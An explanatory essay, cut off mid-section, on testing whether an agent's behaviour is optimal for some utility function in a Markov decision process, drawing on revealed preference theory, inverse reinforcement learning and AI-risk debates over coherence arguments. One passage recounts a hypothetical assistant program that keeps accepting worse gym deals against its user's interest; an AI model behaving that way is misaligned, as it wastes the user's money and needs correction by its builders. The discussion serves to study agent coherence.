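# Testing whether behaviour could be optimal for some utility function in a Markov decision process

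## What the test asks, and the ideas it rests on

To test whether an agent is maximising utility, the tester observes its choices in a known environment and looks for a utility function (a function giving a value to each outcome) under which those choices would have been the best available. Economists worked out the theory for shoppers choosing what to buy. Machine learning researchers study a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which they infer an agent's goal from its behaviour over several steps, with results that depend partly on chance.

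In a small invented example, a potter has one vase to sell. On Monday a dealer offers her 40 euros. She can accept, or she can refuse and take the vase to the Saturday fair. There she could either sell it to a stallholder for a guaranteed 30 euros or enter it in an auction that brings 100 euros or nothing, with equal chances. She accepts the dealer's offer. Is there a utility function for which accepting was her best choice?

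### The model

The potter faces a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Her states are Monday with the dealer, Saturday at the fair, and the vase gone. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Suppose hers is to accept on Monday and, if she is at the fair, to choose the auction. The policy has to cover the fair even though she never gets there if she accepts on Monday.

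A policy is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and the time. People often want to take more into account. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give the example of a choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they reach this choice with 1,000 euros already in their wallet, and to take the 50 if they reach it with nothing. That policy is non-Markovian because the action depends on history.

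A reward is a number attached to each step, here the euros received, and the return is the sum of the rewards along one run. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, a policy determines only a probability distribution over them, called a lottery. The potter has four policies (two choices on Monday times two at the fair), but they produce only three different lotteries over returns. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a policy π and a utility function U of the return G, Lazzati and Metelli write it as J^π(U) = E[U(G)]. They write J\*(U) for the highest expected utility that any policy achieves, and a policy is optimal when its expected utility equals J\*(U).

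| What the potter does | Return | Expected utility if U(g) = g | Expected utility if U(g) = 10√g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the dealer's offer | 40 for sure | 40 | 63.2 |
| Goes to the fair, sells to the stallholder | 30 for sure | 30 | 54.8 |
| Goes to the fair, enters the auction | 100 or 0, even chances | 50 | 50 |

### Two questions

If the potter values money euro for euro, the auction was worth 50 to her and she gave up 10 by accepting. If her utility is 10√g, so that each further euro matters less to her than the one before, accepting was right. A tester can therefore ask two different questions about the same behaviour. The first is whether a particular utility function is compatible with the policy, meaning that the policy is optimal for it. For U(g) = g, the answer is no. The second is whether any function in a stated class is compatible. For the class of increasing functions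 of the return, the answer is yes. The compatible functions in the class form the feasible set. If we fix the scale by setting U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 100, this set contains every increasing function with U(40) of at least 50.

Suppose the potter's neighbour has an identical vase and the same offer from the dealer, but refuses it, goes to the fair and sells to the stallholder for 30. She could have had 40, so no increasing function of the return makes her behaviour optimal. This one comparison rules out the whole class, whereas finding that the potter's behaviour was not optimal under U(g) = g ruled out only that function.

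Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the answer to the existence question is yes. In the standard set-up, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) describe it in *Reward Compatibility*, the researcher assumes that the agent has a true reward function and that the observed policy stands in a known relation to it, then tries to find that function. Infinitely many candidates generally fit, so Lazzati and colleagues instead test individual functions, using an algorithm that takes in one reward function and returns a yes or a no. In their example, an agent can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and eats the muffin. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake fails the test. One that assigns 0 to the muffin and 1 to the cake also fails, by a much wider margin. (They call the margin, J\* minus J^π, the non-compatibility.) The agent could still be maximising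 some other reward function, because any function that gives the muffin the highest reward would pass.

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal, including that of the potter's neighbour. Asking whether a suitable utility function exists is therefore uninformative until the tester specifies a class that excludes constant functions and the subtler ways of making any behaviour count as optimal. Lazzati and Metelli exclude constant functions by allowing only continuous, strictly increasing functions of the return. Without such a rule, it can be easy to miss that a behaviour passes the test only because of a trivial function. In one of their proofs, Lazzati and colleagues use a one-step problem with many states and two actions, where the reward for the second action is zero and the reward for the first must be the same in every state. If an agent picks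 the first action in all states but one, the feasible set of reward functions is not empty, but its only member is the function that is zero everywhere.

### Revealed preference

The existence question comes from economics. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed this proposal. The test does not need his definition, because a shopper who passes has behaved as a utility maximiser would, whatever she was thinking.

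Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the steps from there. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, a consumer cannot reveal a preference for x over y on one occasion and for y over x on another. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to longer chains, in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Both assumed that economists could observe a consumer's entire demand function, which gives what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data, and Afriat, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), a discussion paper that appeared in a journal in 1967, started instead from a finite list of purchases. Varian, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), showed how to run the test on data without assuming a particular formula for the utility function, and gave Afriat's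 condition its current name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

Suppose the record holds T purchases, each with a list of prices p_t and a bundle x_t. The shopper reveals a preference for x_t over another bundle if that other bundle cost no more at the prices p_t, and a strict preference if it cost less. GARP holds when no chain of revealed preferences leads from a bundle back to itself with a strict preference somewhere along it. In the form given by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Afriat's theorem is that the following are equivalent:

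- Some locally non-satiated preference fits the record. "Locally non-satiated" means that arbitrarily close to every bundle there is a better one, which excludes indifference between everything.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

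A utility maximiser of this kind satisfies GARP because a forbidden chain would require the utility of the first bundle to exceed itself. The theorem's main content is the converse, that if the record contains no such chain, a utility function exists and can be built using the inequalities in the third line. There, u_t can be read as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λ_t as the utility of an extra euro at that time.

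Two invented shoppers, Anna and Ben, buy bread and fish over two weeks. In week 1 a loaf costs 1 euro and a fish costs 2 euros. In week 2 the prices are swapped.

| Shopper | Week | Loaves | Fish | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle at this week's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Anna | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

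In week 1 Anna could have bought her week 2 bundle for 8 euros but spent 10 on another, so she strictly prefers the week 1 bundle. In week 2 the week 1 bundle would have cost 14 euros and she spent only 7, so her choice doesn't reveal a preference for the week 2 bundle over it, and there is no cycle. With both λ's set to 1, the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2 and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 7, which u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 0 satisfy. Dziewulski and colleagues then construct the utility of any bundle x as the smallest of the values u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t). For b loaves and f fish, this is the smaller of b + 2f and 2b + f, minus 7. Anna's week 1 spending limits b + 2f to 10, so no bundle she could afford has a utility above 3, and hers has exactly 3. Her week 2 spending limits 2b + f to 7, so no bundle she could afford has a utility above 0, and hers has exactly 0.

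Ben passes over a cheaper bundle in week 1 to buy the one he bought, and in week 2 does the reverse. His utility function would need u₁ > u₂ and u₂ > u₁. None exists, apart from functions that violate non-satiation, such as the constant one. (Afriat later devised an index of how near a record like Ben's comes to passing.)

Anna's function is one of many that fit, since any u₁ from 2 to 7 would have worked. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which restates the theorem as a general test of rational choice, also stresses that the fitting function is not unique. The theorem also shows that if any non-satiated preference fits the purchases, a continuous, concave utility function fits them too, so no record of this kind could show that a shopper's utility function lacks those properties. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that this depends on linear budgets, and that a form of concavity becomes testable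 when budgets are curved. The set of options an agent chooses from therefore affects what a tester can learn about its utility function.

### From purchases to policies

In an MDP, the menu consists of the lotteries that the available policies can produce. Green and Osband (1989), in *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility*, studied an intermediate case in which the set of actions is fixed and the probabilities vary. An example is a doctor who chooses each patient's treatment according to how likely the possible diagnoses are. The doctor's behaviour is a rule that maps situations to actions, much like a policy, and a system of linear inequalities determines whether any utility function fits it.

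Some rules fail the test. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor prescribes a drug when the probability of an infection is 20 or 60 per cent, but operates when it is 40 per cent. The expected utility of the drug minus that of the operation is a linear function of the probability. If this difference is at least zero at 20 and 60 per cent, it cannot be negative at 40, so the operation can at best tie with the drug there. A tie would make the difference zero at 40 per cent, and a straight line that is zero there without being negative at 20 or 60 must be zero everywhere. The doctor would then be indifferent between the two treatments at every probability. Green and Osband exclude this case by requiring each action to be strictly the best for some probabilities. Without that requirement, they note, a constant utility function would fit every pattern.

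An MDP involves a sequence of such choices. One policy covers every state the agent might reach, and choices in different states can conflict much as Ben's two weeks do. For example, chance might put an agent in one of two rooms, both stocked with tea and coffee, and the agent might take tea in one and coffee in the other. If utility can depend only on the drink, this policy is optimal only if tea and coffee have equal utility. The observed policy must also do at least as well as every other complete policy, and there are usually a great many. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, deterministic Markovian policies alone. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes that demonstrations give information only about the performance of the policy that produced them. If the agent is optimal, the tester learns that no other policy does better,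 but not how the other policies rank among themselves.

Because choices lead to lotteries, the tester has to judge the policy, not the outcome it happened to produce. If the potter had entered the auction and come home with nothing, her choice could still have been optimal.

The largest difference from Afriat's setting is that later choices affect the worth of earlier ones. Anna's week 1 basket was worth the same to her whatever she bought in week 2, but the worth of refusing the dealer depends on what one plans to do next. For someone who values money euro for euro, refusing is worth 50 if she means to enter the auction and 30 if she means to sell to the stallholder. The neighbour's two choices would each pass if tested alone. Someone willing to gamble on the auction could refuse the dealer on Monday, and someone who dislikes gambling could take the sure 30 on Saturday. But with the scale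 fixed as before, the refusal is optimal only if U(40) is at most 50, and the sale only if U(30) is at least 50, and no increasing function satisfies both.

The full test runs in this order:

1. Decide what the utility function may depend on (final states, returns or whole histories) and which functions to exclude.
2. Check whether any function left in the class makes the observed policy at least as good as every other policy.
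3. For a given function that fails, calculate the non-compatibility, and set a threshold for the largest gap that still counts as a pass.
4. After a pass, find out how often behaviour that maximises nothing in the class would have passed as well.
5. After a failure, look for the cause, which may lie in the class of functions, in the model of the environment or in the agent.
6. Work out what the feasible set settles about the agent's values and what it leaves open.

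## Choosing what the utility function is allowed to depend on

The potter's neighbour refused the dealer's 40 euros and took 30 at the fair. She fails the test if her utility can depend only on the money she receives and must increase with it. If it can also depend on where she spends her Saturday, she passes, because she might like fairs enough to give up 10 euros for one. If the tester lets utility depend on enough things, every behaviour passes.

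### Three passes that show nothing

Any behaviour passes the test if the utility function can be constant. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which describes the set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. As Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, this set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one would exclude that function but not functions arbitrarily close to zero, because a reward function that fits still fits after every reward is divided by a million. Ng and Russell instead look for the function that puts the widest gap between the agent's actions and the next best ones, while limiting the size of the rewards.

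Behaviour can also pass the test if the tester rewards the agent for whatever it does. Suppose the reward may depend on the state and the action. The tester can then set it to 0 when the agent takes the action its policy prescribes and to −1 when it takes any other. The observed policy collects 0 at every step, and no other policy can do better. This reward function is not constant, so a ban on constant functions does not exclude it.

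*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this construction to prove a more general result. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward function exactly when there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set consists of all the policies that keep to the lists. Some behaviour therefore fails the test even when rewards depend on both states and actions. For example, an agent on a grid might pick a compass direction at the start of each run and never turn, using all four directions over many runs. If "always north", "always east" and the other two are all optimal, then all four directions must be permitted in every cell, so moving at random is optimal too. The agent passes only with a reward function under which every policy is optimal. Rewards on states and actions therefore work for any deterministic Markovian policy, but not for every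 policy that depends on history.

Even this limit disappears if the utility function can depend on whole histories. The tester can assign 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes given what came before, and 0 to all other histories. The observed policy then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum, even if its actions depend on the past and outcomes are partly random. With only one recorded run, the tester can assign 1 to that run and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

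### An agent that always switches rooms

An invented example with two rooms shows why this choice matters. At each step the agent can stay or switch rooms, and it always switches. If the reward may depend on both the state and the action, the tester can assign 1 to switching and 0 to staying, and the agent passes the test.

Now suppose that the reward may depend only on the room: R₁ for each step in room 1 and R₂ for each step in room 2. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Write V₁ for the discounted sum that the agent's policy earns starting in room 1, and V₂ for the sum starting in room 2. Because the agent always switches,

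V₁ = R₁ + γV₂ and V₂ = R₂ + γV₁.

In room 1, the agent could stay for one step and then resume switching, which would earn R₁ + γV₁. If switching is optimal, this cannot exceed R₁ + γV₂, so V₂ is at least V₁. The same comparison in room 2 shows that V₁ is at least V₂, so the two are equal. Substituting V for both in the equations gives R₁ = V − γV = R₂, so the reward must be constant.

Any other reward leaves a shortfall. With R₁ = 1, R₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in room 1 and stays there earns 10, and the one that keeps switching earns about 5.3. (The argument needs γ to be above zero. At γ = 0 only the present room counts, no action can change that, and every policy is optimal again.)

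Rewards on states and actions bring a further difficulty, because a function can vary and still make every policy optimal. Again with γ = 0.9, take these rewards:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| In room 1 | 1 | 10 |
| In room 2 | 0 | −9 |

An agent that always stays in room 1 collects 1 at each step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that keeps switching rooms collects 10, then −9 (worth −8.1 after discounting), then 10 again (worth 8.1), and its total also tends to 10. Every policy that starts in room 1 earns 10, and every policy that starts in room 2 earns 0. A tester who wants to exclude empty passes should therefore require the function to make at least one available policy worse than the best, not just to vary.

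Abel, Dabney and colleagues impose a condition of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They study the reverse problem, in which a designer chooses a reward function to make an agent carry out a given task. The zero reward satisfies their inequalities too, so they exclude it by requiring a better policy to beat a worse one by at least some positive margin.

The result for the two rooms also depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the agent's previous room, the tester can reward the agent whenever it has changed rooms, so it passes without any reward on actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions a similar remedy for a task that Abel and colleagues prove impossible to express, in which an agent must take a different action in each of two states. A reward function can express this task if the state is constructed suitably. This is useful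 to a designer, but a tester has to watch for it because each piece of the past added to the state moves the test closer to one over whole histories, which any behaviour passes.

### Why one run from one start is not enough

Restricting utility to the final state does not help if the tester has seen the agent only once. Suppose each action has only one possible result, and the agent starts in room 1, switches rooms three times and stops in room 2. This behaviour is optimal if ending in room 2 has utility 1 and ending in room 1 has utility 0. The same method works for any single path in a deterministic environment, because the tester can always give the highest utility to the state where the path ended.

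A second run, from room 2, changes the result. Three switches take the agent to room 1, although it could have ended in room 2. The first run is optimal only if ending in room 2 is worth at least as much as ending in room 1, and the second only if the reverse is true, so only a constant function fits both. To find conflicts like this, the tester needs to know how the agent behaves from many starting states, including ones it seldom or never reaches by itself.

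Scoring a policy only from the start state ignores what it would do in states it never reaches. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states, in which an agent starts in the left state and never reaches the right one if it takes action 2. If two policies both take action 2 on the left but differ on the right, no reward function can rank one above the other, because they always have the same value from the start. The paper still scores policies from the start state, for simplicity, but mentions a stricter alternative that compares them from every state. A tester can apply the stricter standard by requiring the observed policy to be optimal from every state.

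The potter example shows the difference. Under U(g) = 10√g, her full policy is optimal from Monday but not from Saturday, when she would enter the auction even though the stallholder's sure 30 euros would give her higher expected utility. Under U(g) = g, it is optimal from Saturday but not from Monday. With U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 100 as before, the policy is optimal from both days only if U(30) is at most 50 and U(40) is at least 50, for example U(30) = 45 and U(40) = 55. Some utility functions therefore still fit her full policy, but requiring her Saturday choice to be optimal, a choice she never faces under this policy, rules out many of the functions that fit her behaviour on Monday.

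A tester who only watches the potter sell her vase learns nothing about what she would do at the fair. The tester could find out by taking her there. If the agent being tested is a computer program, the tester can run it from a chosen state and see what it does.

### Whether coherence arguments have any content

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued over whether passing the test this easily makes utility maximisation an empty idea. Their dispute concerns coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will lose things it values. AI Impacts describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. She would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with and less money. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded from such arguments that a sufficiently optimised agent will appear coherent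 to us. Some writers went further and expected such an agent to be goal-directed, steadily pushing the world towards particular results.

Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his case with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. If this creature counts as a utility maximiser, we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

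The utility function over histories described above proves that every behaviour is optimal for some utility function. But the proof works only if the utility function may depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. With a narrower class of utility functions, some behaviours fail the test, as the example of the agent in the two rooms shows.

Richard Ngo tried to say what a narrower claim would be. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) he points out that the standard axioms of expected utility apply to hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas an observer sees choices spread out over time. He offers two ways to bridge the gap:

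- Outcomes are world-states, snapshots of the universe at one instant. Behaviour is coherent if each state has a fixed value and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, counting the value of the states that follow.
- Outcomes are world-trajectories, complete courses of events from beginning to end. No set of observed choices can then be incoherent.

His example is a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying 50 dollars for each leg. If outcomes are trajectories, she may like travelling in a circle. If outcomes are states, and she could have stayed in any of the cities, her choices conflict in the same way as those of the agent that keeps switching rooms.

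Ngo doubts that the definition with states can support Yudkowsky's claim. No theorem requires an agent's utility to depend on states rather than trajectories, and some ordinary goals cannot be expressed in terms of single states. For example, a writer who wants her book to have at least one reader every year for the next thousand years cannot tell from the state of the world in any one year whether she has succeeded. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. If her utility may depend on any such detail, she never faces the same choice twice, and the definition with states rules out as little behaviour as the one with trajectories. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's overall argument.

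The point about states that never recur matters most for a test. In a Markov decision process, the tester decides which differences make two situations different states, so the problem arises when the tester draws up the model. Treating San Francisco in the morning and San Francisco in the evening as one state assumes that the traveller does not care about the differences between them. If she fails the test, the reason may be that this assumption is wrong and she is perfectly consistent about things the model leaves out.

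Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence arguments are still relevant. If parts of the internal machinery that produces an agent's choices conflict, the agent has a reason to change, even if an outsider can think of a utility function that fits everything it has done so far. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one at 7 dollars that adds morning classes, and then accepts a discount of 1 dollar for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying 6 dollars a week for less than it first got for 5. A preference for agreeing to things would explain all three choices. But if the program in fact prefers its user to keep the money, both it and the people who built it have a reason to correct its behaviour.

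Grace expects such corrections to lead to ordinary goals more often than to strange ones. An agent that was vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of colours. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis and doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people remain inconsistent in some well-known choices between gambles. According to AI Impacts, the pressure would work only if the agent can notice the conflict, stands to lose enough to care, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its preferences.

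This argument is about which agents are likely to exist. It does not turn a pass into a failure, because a tester who sees only behaviour cannot check for internal conflicts. It does give some reason to leave far-fetched utility functions out of the class, but that reason is only as strong as Grace's guesses about how agents change.

In a reply that bears more directly on the test, John Wentworth argues that coherence concerns utility over something specific, preferably something distant from the decision, such as the state of the world at a final time. If the tester may assign rewards at every step, any behaviour passes. He proves that if only the final state has value, some policies in a deterministic environment are optimal only for constant utility functions.

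The theorem shows that coherence has content, but it does not show why utility should be assigned to final states. For an AI system, the reason might be that its developers trained it by scoring the results of long tasks, which would tend to weed out systems that go round in circles. A tester would have to establish separately whether the system was trained this way. Shah's argument still holds against anyone who tries to infer goals from coherence without such evidence about training.

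### What a tester can choose

The main options run from classes that reject a lot to one that rejects nothing.

| What the utility function may depend on | An example that fails | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The final state | An agent that swaps rooms, from either start | How the agent got there |
| The rooms or other states visited, with discounting | The same agent | The actions themselves, and the order of past events |
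| The return, through an increasing function | The potter's neighbour | Anything that the reward does not count, such as a liking for fairs |
| States and actions at each step | The agent that never turns but varies its direction between runs | Links between choices at different steps |
| Whole histories | None | Nothing |

A utility function over final states suits an agent that has to finish a job by a known time, when it doesn't matter how the agent does it. A chess program is an example if only the result of the game counts. Such a function is a poor fit for the writer of the thousand-year book, unless the state includes a reliable record of her readers. The tester can add that record but should justify it for that specific goal, because if the state recorded everything, utility could again depend on the whole history.

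Rewards on states can represent things that matter throughout, such as staying warm, but the tester must then choose γ or say which values of it count. Ng and Russell's paper uses rewards on states alone. According to Vaidyanath, this keeps the mathematics simple, and extending it to actions is easy. The extension may be a detail to someone who already believes that the agent is maximising a reward, but if the question is whether it maximises any reward at all, allowing rewards on actions makes the answer yes for every deterministic Markovian policy.

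Increasing functions of the return, the class that Lazzati and Metelli use, work well when the tester already knows what the agent is collecting and wants to leave its attitude to risk open. The class also lets past earnings affect whether the agent gambles. But it assumes that more is always better and that nothing else counts, so when the potter's neighbour fails the test, the tester still can't tell whether she was confused or was enjoying how she spent her Saturday.

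Each of these classes must at least exclude constant functions, but that is not always enough. Suppose the agent in the two rooms also chooses between tea and water at every step and always takes tea. If the reward may depend on the drink as well as the room, a function that values tea and ignores the rooms makes the whole policy optimal. At least one available policy is now worse than the best, so passing the test is not trivial, but it gives no information about the switching. The tester could require the observed policy to be the only optimal one, which would rule out this function but also fail an agent that is indifferent between the rooms. Strictly increasing functions of the return avoid the problem when everything the agent chooses affects the return, because every extra euro of return increases utility.

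The tester should also fix the scale of the utility function, for example by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. Otherwise, if a small shortfall counts as a pass, the tester can make any shortfall small enough by shrinking the utility function. It is best to fix the class, the states and the scale before looking at the behaviour, because a tester who lets the utility function depend on more things after each failure will eventually reach a class in which the agent passes.

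## Checking a known policy when actions have certain results

The test is easiest when utility depends only on the final state, each action has exactly one result, and the tester knows what the agent would do in every state at every time. From any position (a state at a particular time), the policy then leads to one final state, which the tester can compare with the other final states the agent could have reached from there.

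### Drawing the arrows

1. For each position, follow the policy to the end and note which final state it reaches.
2. List the other final states the agent could have reached from that position.
3. Draw an arrow from the final state the policy reaches to each state on the list. An arrow from X to Y means that X is worth at least as much as Y.
4. Put two final states in the same group if a chain of arrows leads from each to the other. A state with no such partner forms a group by itself.
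5. If all the final states are in one group, only constant utility functions are compatible with the policy. If there are several groups, a non-constant one is compatible too.

To see why the last step is right, let U be the utility function. From each position, the policy gets the utility of the final state it reaches, and no alternative can get more than the highest utility on the list. The policy is therefore optimal from every position exactly when U(X) ≥ U(Y) for every arrow from X to Y. If all the final states are in one group, then chains of arrows connect any two of them, X and Y, in both directions. These chains give U(X) ≥ U(Y) and U(Y) ≥ U(X), so all the utilities are equal.

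If there are several groups, the arrows between them cannot form a loop, because a loop would have merged the groups it passed through. The tester can therefore number the groups from the bottom up. A group gets 0 if none of its arrows lead to another group, and otherwise gets one more than the highest number among the other groups its arrows lead to. These numbers work as utilities because each group's number is higher than that of any other group its arrows lead to. If no arrows run between groups, the tester can give the groups any numbers.

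In that last case, the policy passes trivially. Suppose the agent starts on one of two islands with no ferry between them, and the final states on each island form a single group. A utility function can rank one island above the other, but the agent can't affect which island it ends on, so every policy is optimal. The tester can exclude such cases by requiring at least one arrow between different groups.

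### Three huts

In an invented example, two hikers, Ida and Jonas, each always take the same path at any given trail junction. Each junction has paths to two of the three huts A, B and C, and utility can depend only on the hut where the hiker spends the night.

| Junction | Huts within reach | Ida's choice | Jonas's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | A | A |
| 2 | B or C | B | B |
| 3 | A or C | C | A |

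Jonas's choices give arrows from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. There is no loop, so each hut is its own group, and numbering the groups from the bottom gives C a utility of 0, B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 2. Ida's choices give arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. These form a loop, so all three huts are in one group and only a constant utility function fits.

A tester who compared Ida's choices two at a time would miss this conflict, because no two junctions offer the same pair of huts and any two of her choices fit some ranking of the three. Samuelson's weak axiom has the same weakness, which Houthakker's rule about chains removes. Rose showed in 1958 that the weak axiom rules out longer cycles if there are only two goods, and Gale showed in 1960 that it does not if there are more (recounted in Bossert and Suzumura, 2009, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*).

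Ida may still have a sensible reason for each choice. Bossert and Suzumura cite Howard Raiffa's example of Mr Jones, who compares properties two at a time and might prefer whichever is better on more of the three criteria of cost, space and location. Suppose Ida compares huts this way on food, views and quiet. The food is best at A, then B, then C. The views are best at B, then C, then A. The quietest hut is C, then A, then B. A beats B on food and quiet, B beats C on food and views, and C beats A on views and quiet, which matches her choices.

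### Policies with several steps

Now suppose the hikers start from a car park with paths to all three junctions, and Jonas always walks to junction 2. He ends up at B, although he could have reached A, so we add an arrow from B to A. An arrow already ran from A to B, so these two huts form a group, with C below them. The numbering gives A and B a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0.

The tester only needs to consider what would happen if the agent departed from its policy for one step and then resumed it, rather than list everything the agent could reach. If Jonas walked to junction 1 or 3 instead and then made his usual choice, he would end up at A, which gives the arrow from B to A. Junction 2 already gives the arrow from B to C.

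This shortcut works in general because any route to a final state is a series of single steps. At each step, the one-step comparison shows that the policy's outcome from the current position is worth at least as much as its outcome from the next position on the route. Chaining these comparisons to the end of the route gives the same arrow as the full list. In the earlier example with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, the tester needs 100 comparisons, two for each of the 50 positions, instead of one for every other policy.

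John Wentworth's April 2024 post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a related check for programs that store a value for every state at every time and move to the state with the highest value. In his example, a player changes a number over several turns, and only the final number matters. From 23, the player can stay put or move to 22, 25 or 70, so the value stored for 23 at turn 5 should equal the highest value stored for any of those four numbers at turn 6. A tester can check this without knowing what any final number is worth.

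A program whose values break this rule can still maximise a utility function over final states. For example, adding 1 to every value stored for turn 5 would break the rule but leave all the program's choices unchanged. Wentworth's conclusion that such a program maximises no utility function over final states is therefore too strong. The arrow test avoids this problem because it uses only the program's choices.

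### The toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post from August 2024, presents Wentworth's theorem that some policies are optimal only for constant utility functions. Under the theorem, these are exactly the policies with "inconsistent revealed preferences transitively between all final states".

His example of such a policy is an agent that could move to any state at any step but always stays where it is. Because it stays put whichever state it starts in, the policy is optimal only if each state is worth at least as much as every other state.

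The general proof works backwards from the end. V(S, t) is the value of the best final state the agent can reach from state S at time t. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest V. Suppose the agent could move to either P or Q from each of two states, and the policy moves to P from one and to Q from the other. Wentworth calls this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, P and Q must have equal values, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, the utility function must be constant.

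The proof must also show that if the chains do not connect all the final states, some non-constant utility function fits. Wentworth groups the final states into classes by the equalities, then numbers the classes in order of preference. This requires the preferences between classes to have no cycles, and he says they have none because any cycle would be another inconsistent preference.

Ida's choices show that this does not follow from his definition. She never faces the same pair of huts at two junctions, so she has no inconsistent revealed preference in his sense. No huts are therefore set equal, each hut is in its own class, and the preferences between classes form a loop that no assignment of numbers can match. Her policy is optimal only for a constant function, but the theorem as worded does not count it among such policies. The theorem can be fixed by requiring equal values for everything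 in a loop of preferences, however long the loop is, as the arrow test does when it forms its groups. Wentworth probably intended this, since *Coherence of Caches and Agents* works through a loop between a cookie, a pizza and a carrot and finds that all three must have the same value. The rest of the theorem is unaffected.

Unlike the story about swapping fruit, the proof does not involve anyone exploiting the agent through trades. One reader objected that it assumes utilities over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems are usually meant to derive a utility function from preferences. That objection matters for showing that rational agents must have utility functions, but not for testing whether some utility function fits a known policy.

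### Ties and strict preferences

When Jonas starts from the car park, he passes the test with a function that gives A and B equal utility. This function is not constant, but it makes his choice of A at junction 1 no better than B. A stricter test would require the final state he reaches from each position to have higher utility than every other final state he could reach from there. Such a function exists exactly when the arrows form no loops, so that every group contains a single final state. Jonas passes this stricter test if the tester counts only the junctions, but fails it if the tester includes the car park.

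*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gets a strict version of the test by assuming that agents randomise between tied options, so an agent that never randomises has no ties. This assumption is too strong when applied to actions. A hiker who wants to reach A and has Jonas's habits at the junctions could go through junction 1 or junction 3, and would fail the test just for always taking the same route. It is better to compare final states than actions.

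Afriat's theorem uses prices to infer strict preferences. A shopper who passes over a cheaper bundle could have bought it and a little more of something, so she must strictly prefer what she bought. Dziewulski and colleagues show that this reasoning fails if goods come only in whole units. In their example, a shopper buys one unit of a good that costs 3 when another good costs 2, and when the prices are swapped she buys one unit of the other good. This violates GARP, but each time she could afford only one unit of either good, so both choices are optimal if she values the goods equally. Choices between final states don't show strict preferences either, because there is nothing left over to spend.

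The tester can instead add strict arrows based on outside knowledge. If more money is always better, a strict arrow runs from 40 euros to 30. The potter's neighbour took a sure 30 when she could have had a sure 40, so her choice adds an ordinary arrow from 30 to 40 and completes a loop. Dziewulski and colleagues report a theorem that some preference fits both the choices and the outside knowledge exactly when no loop contains a strict arrow. If there are finitely many final states, the tester can turn that preference into a utility function.

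### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Wentworth says his theorem extends easily to policies that fall short of optimal by up to some small ε. An inconsistent preference between two states then means that their values differ by at most ε, not that they are equal.

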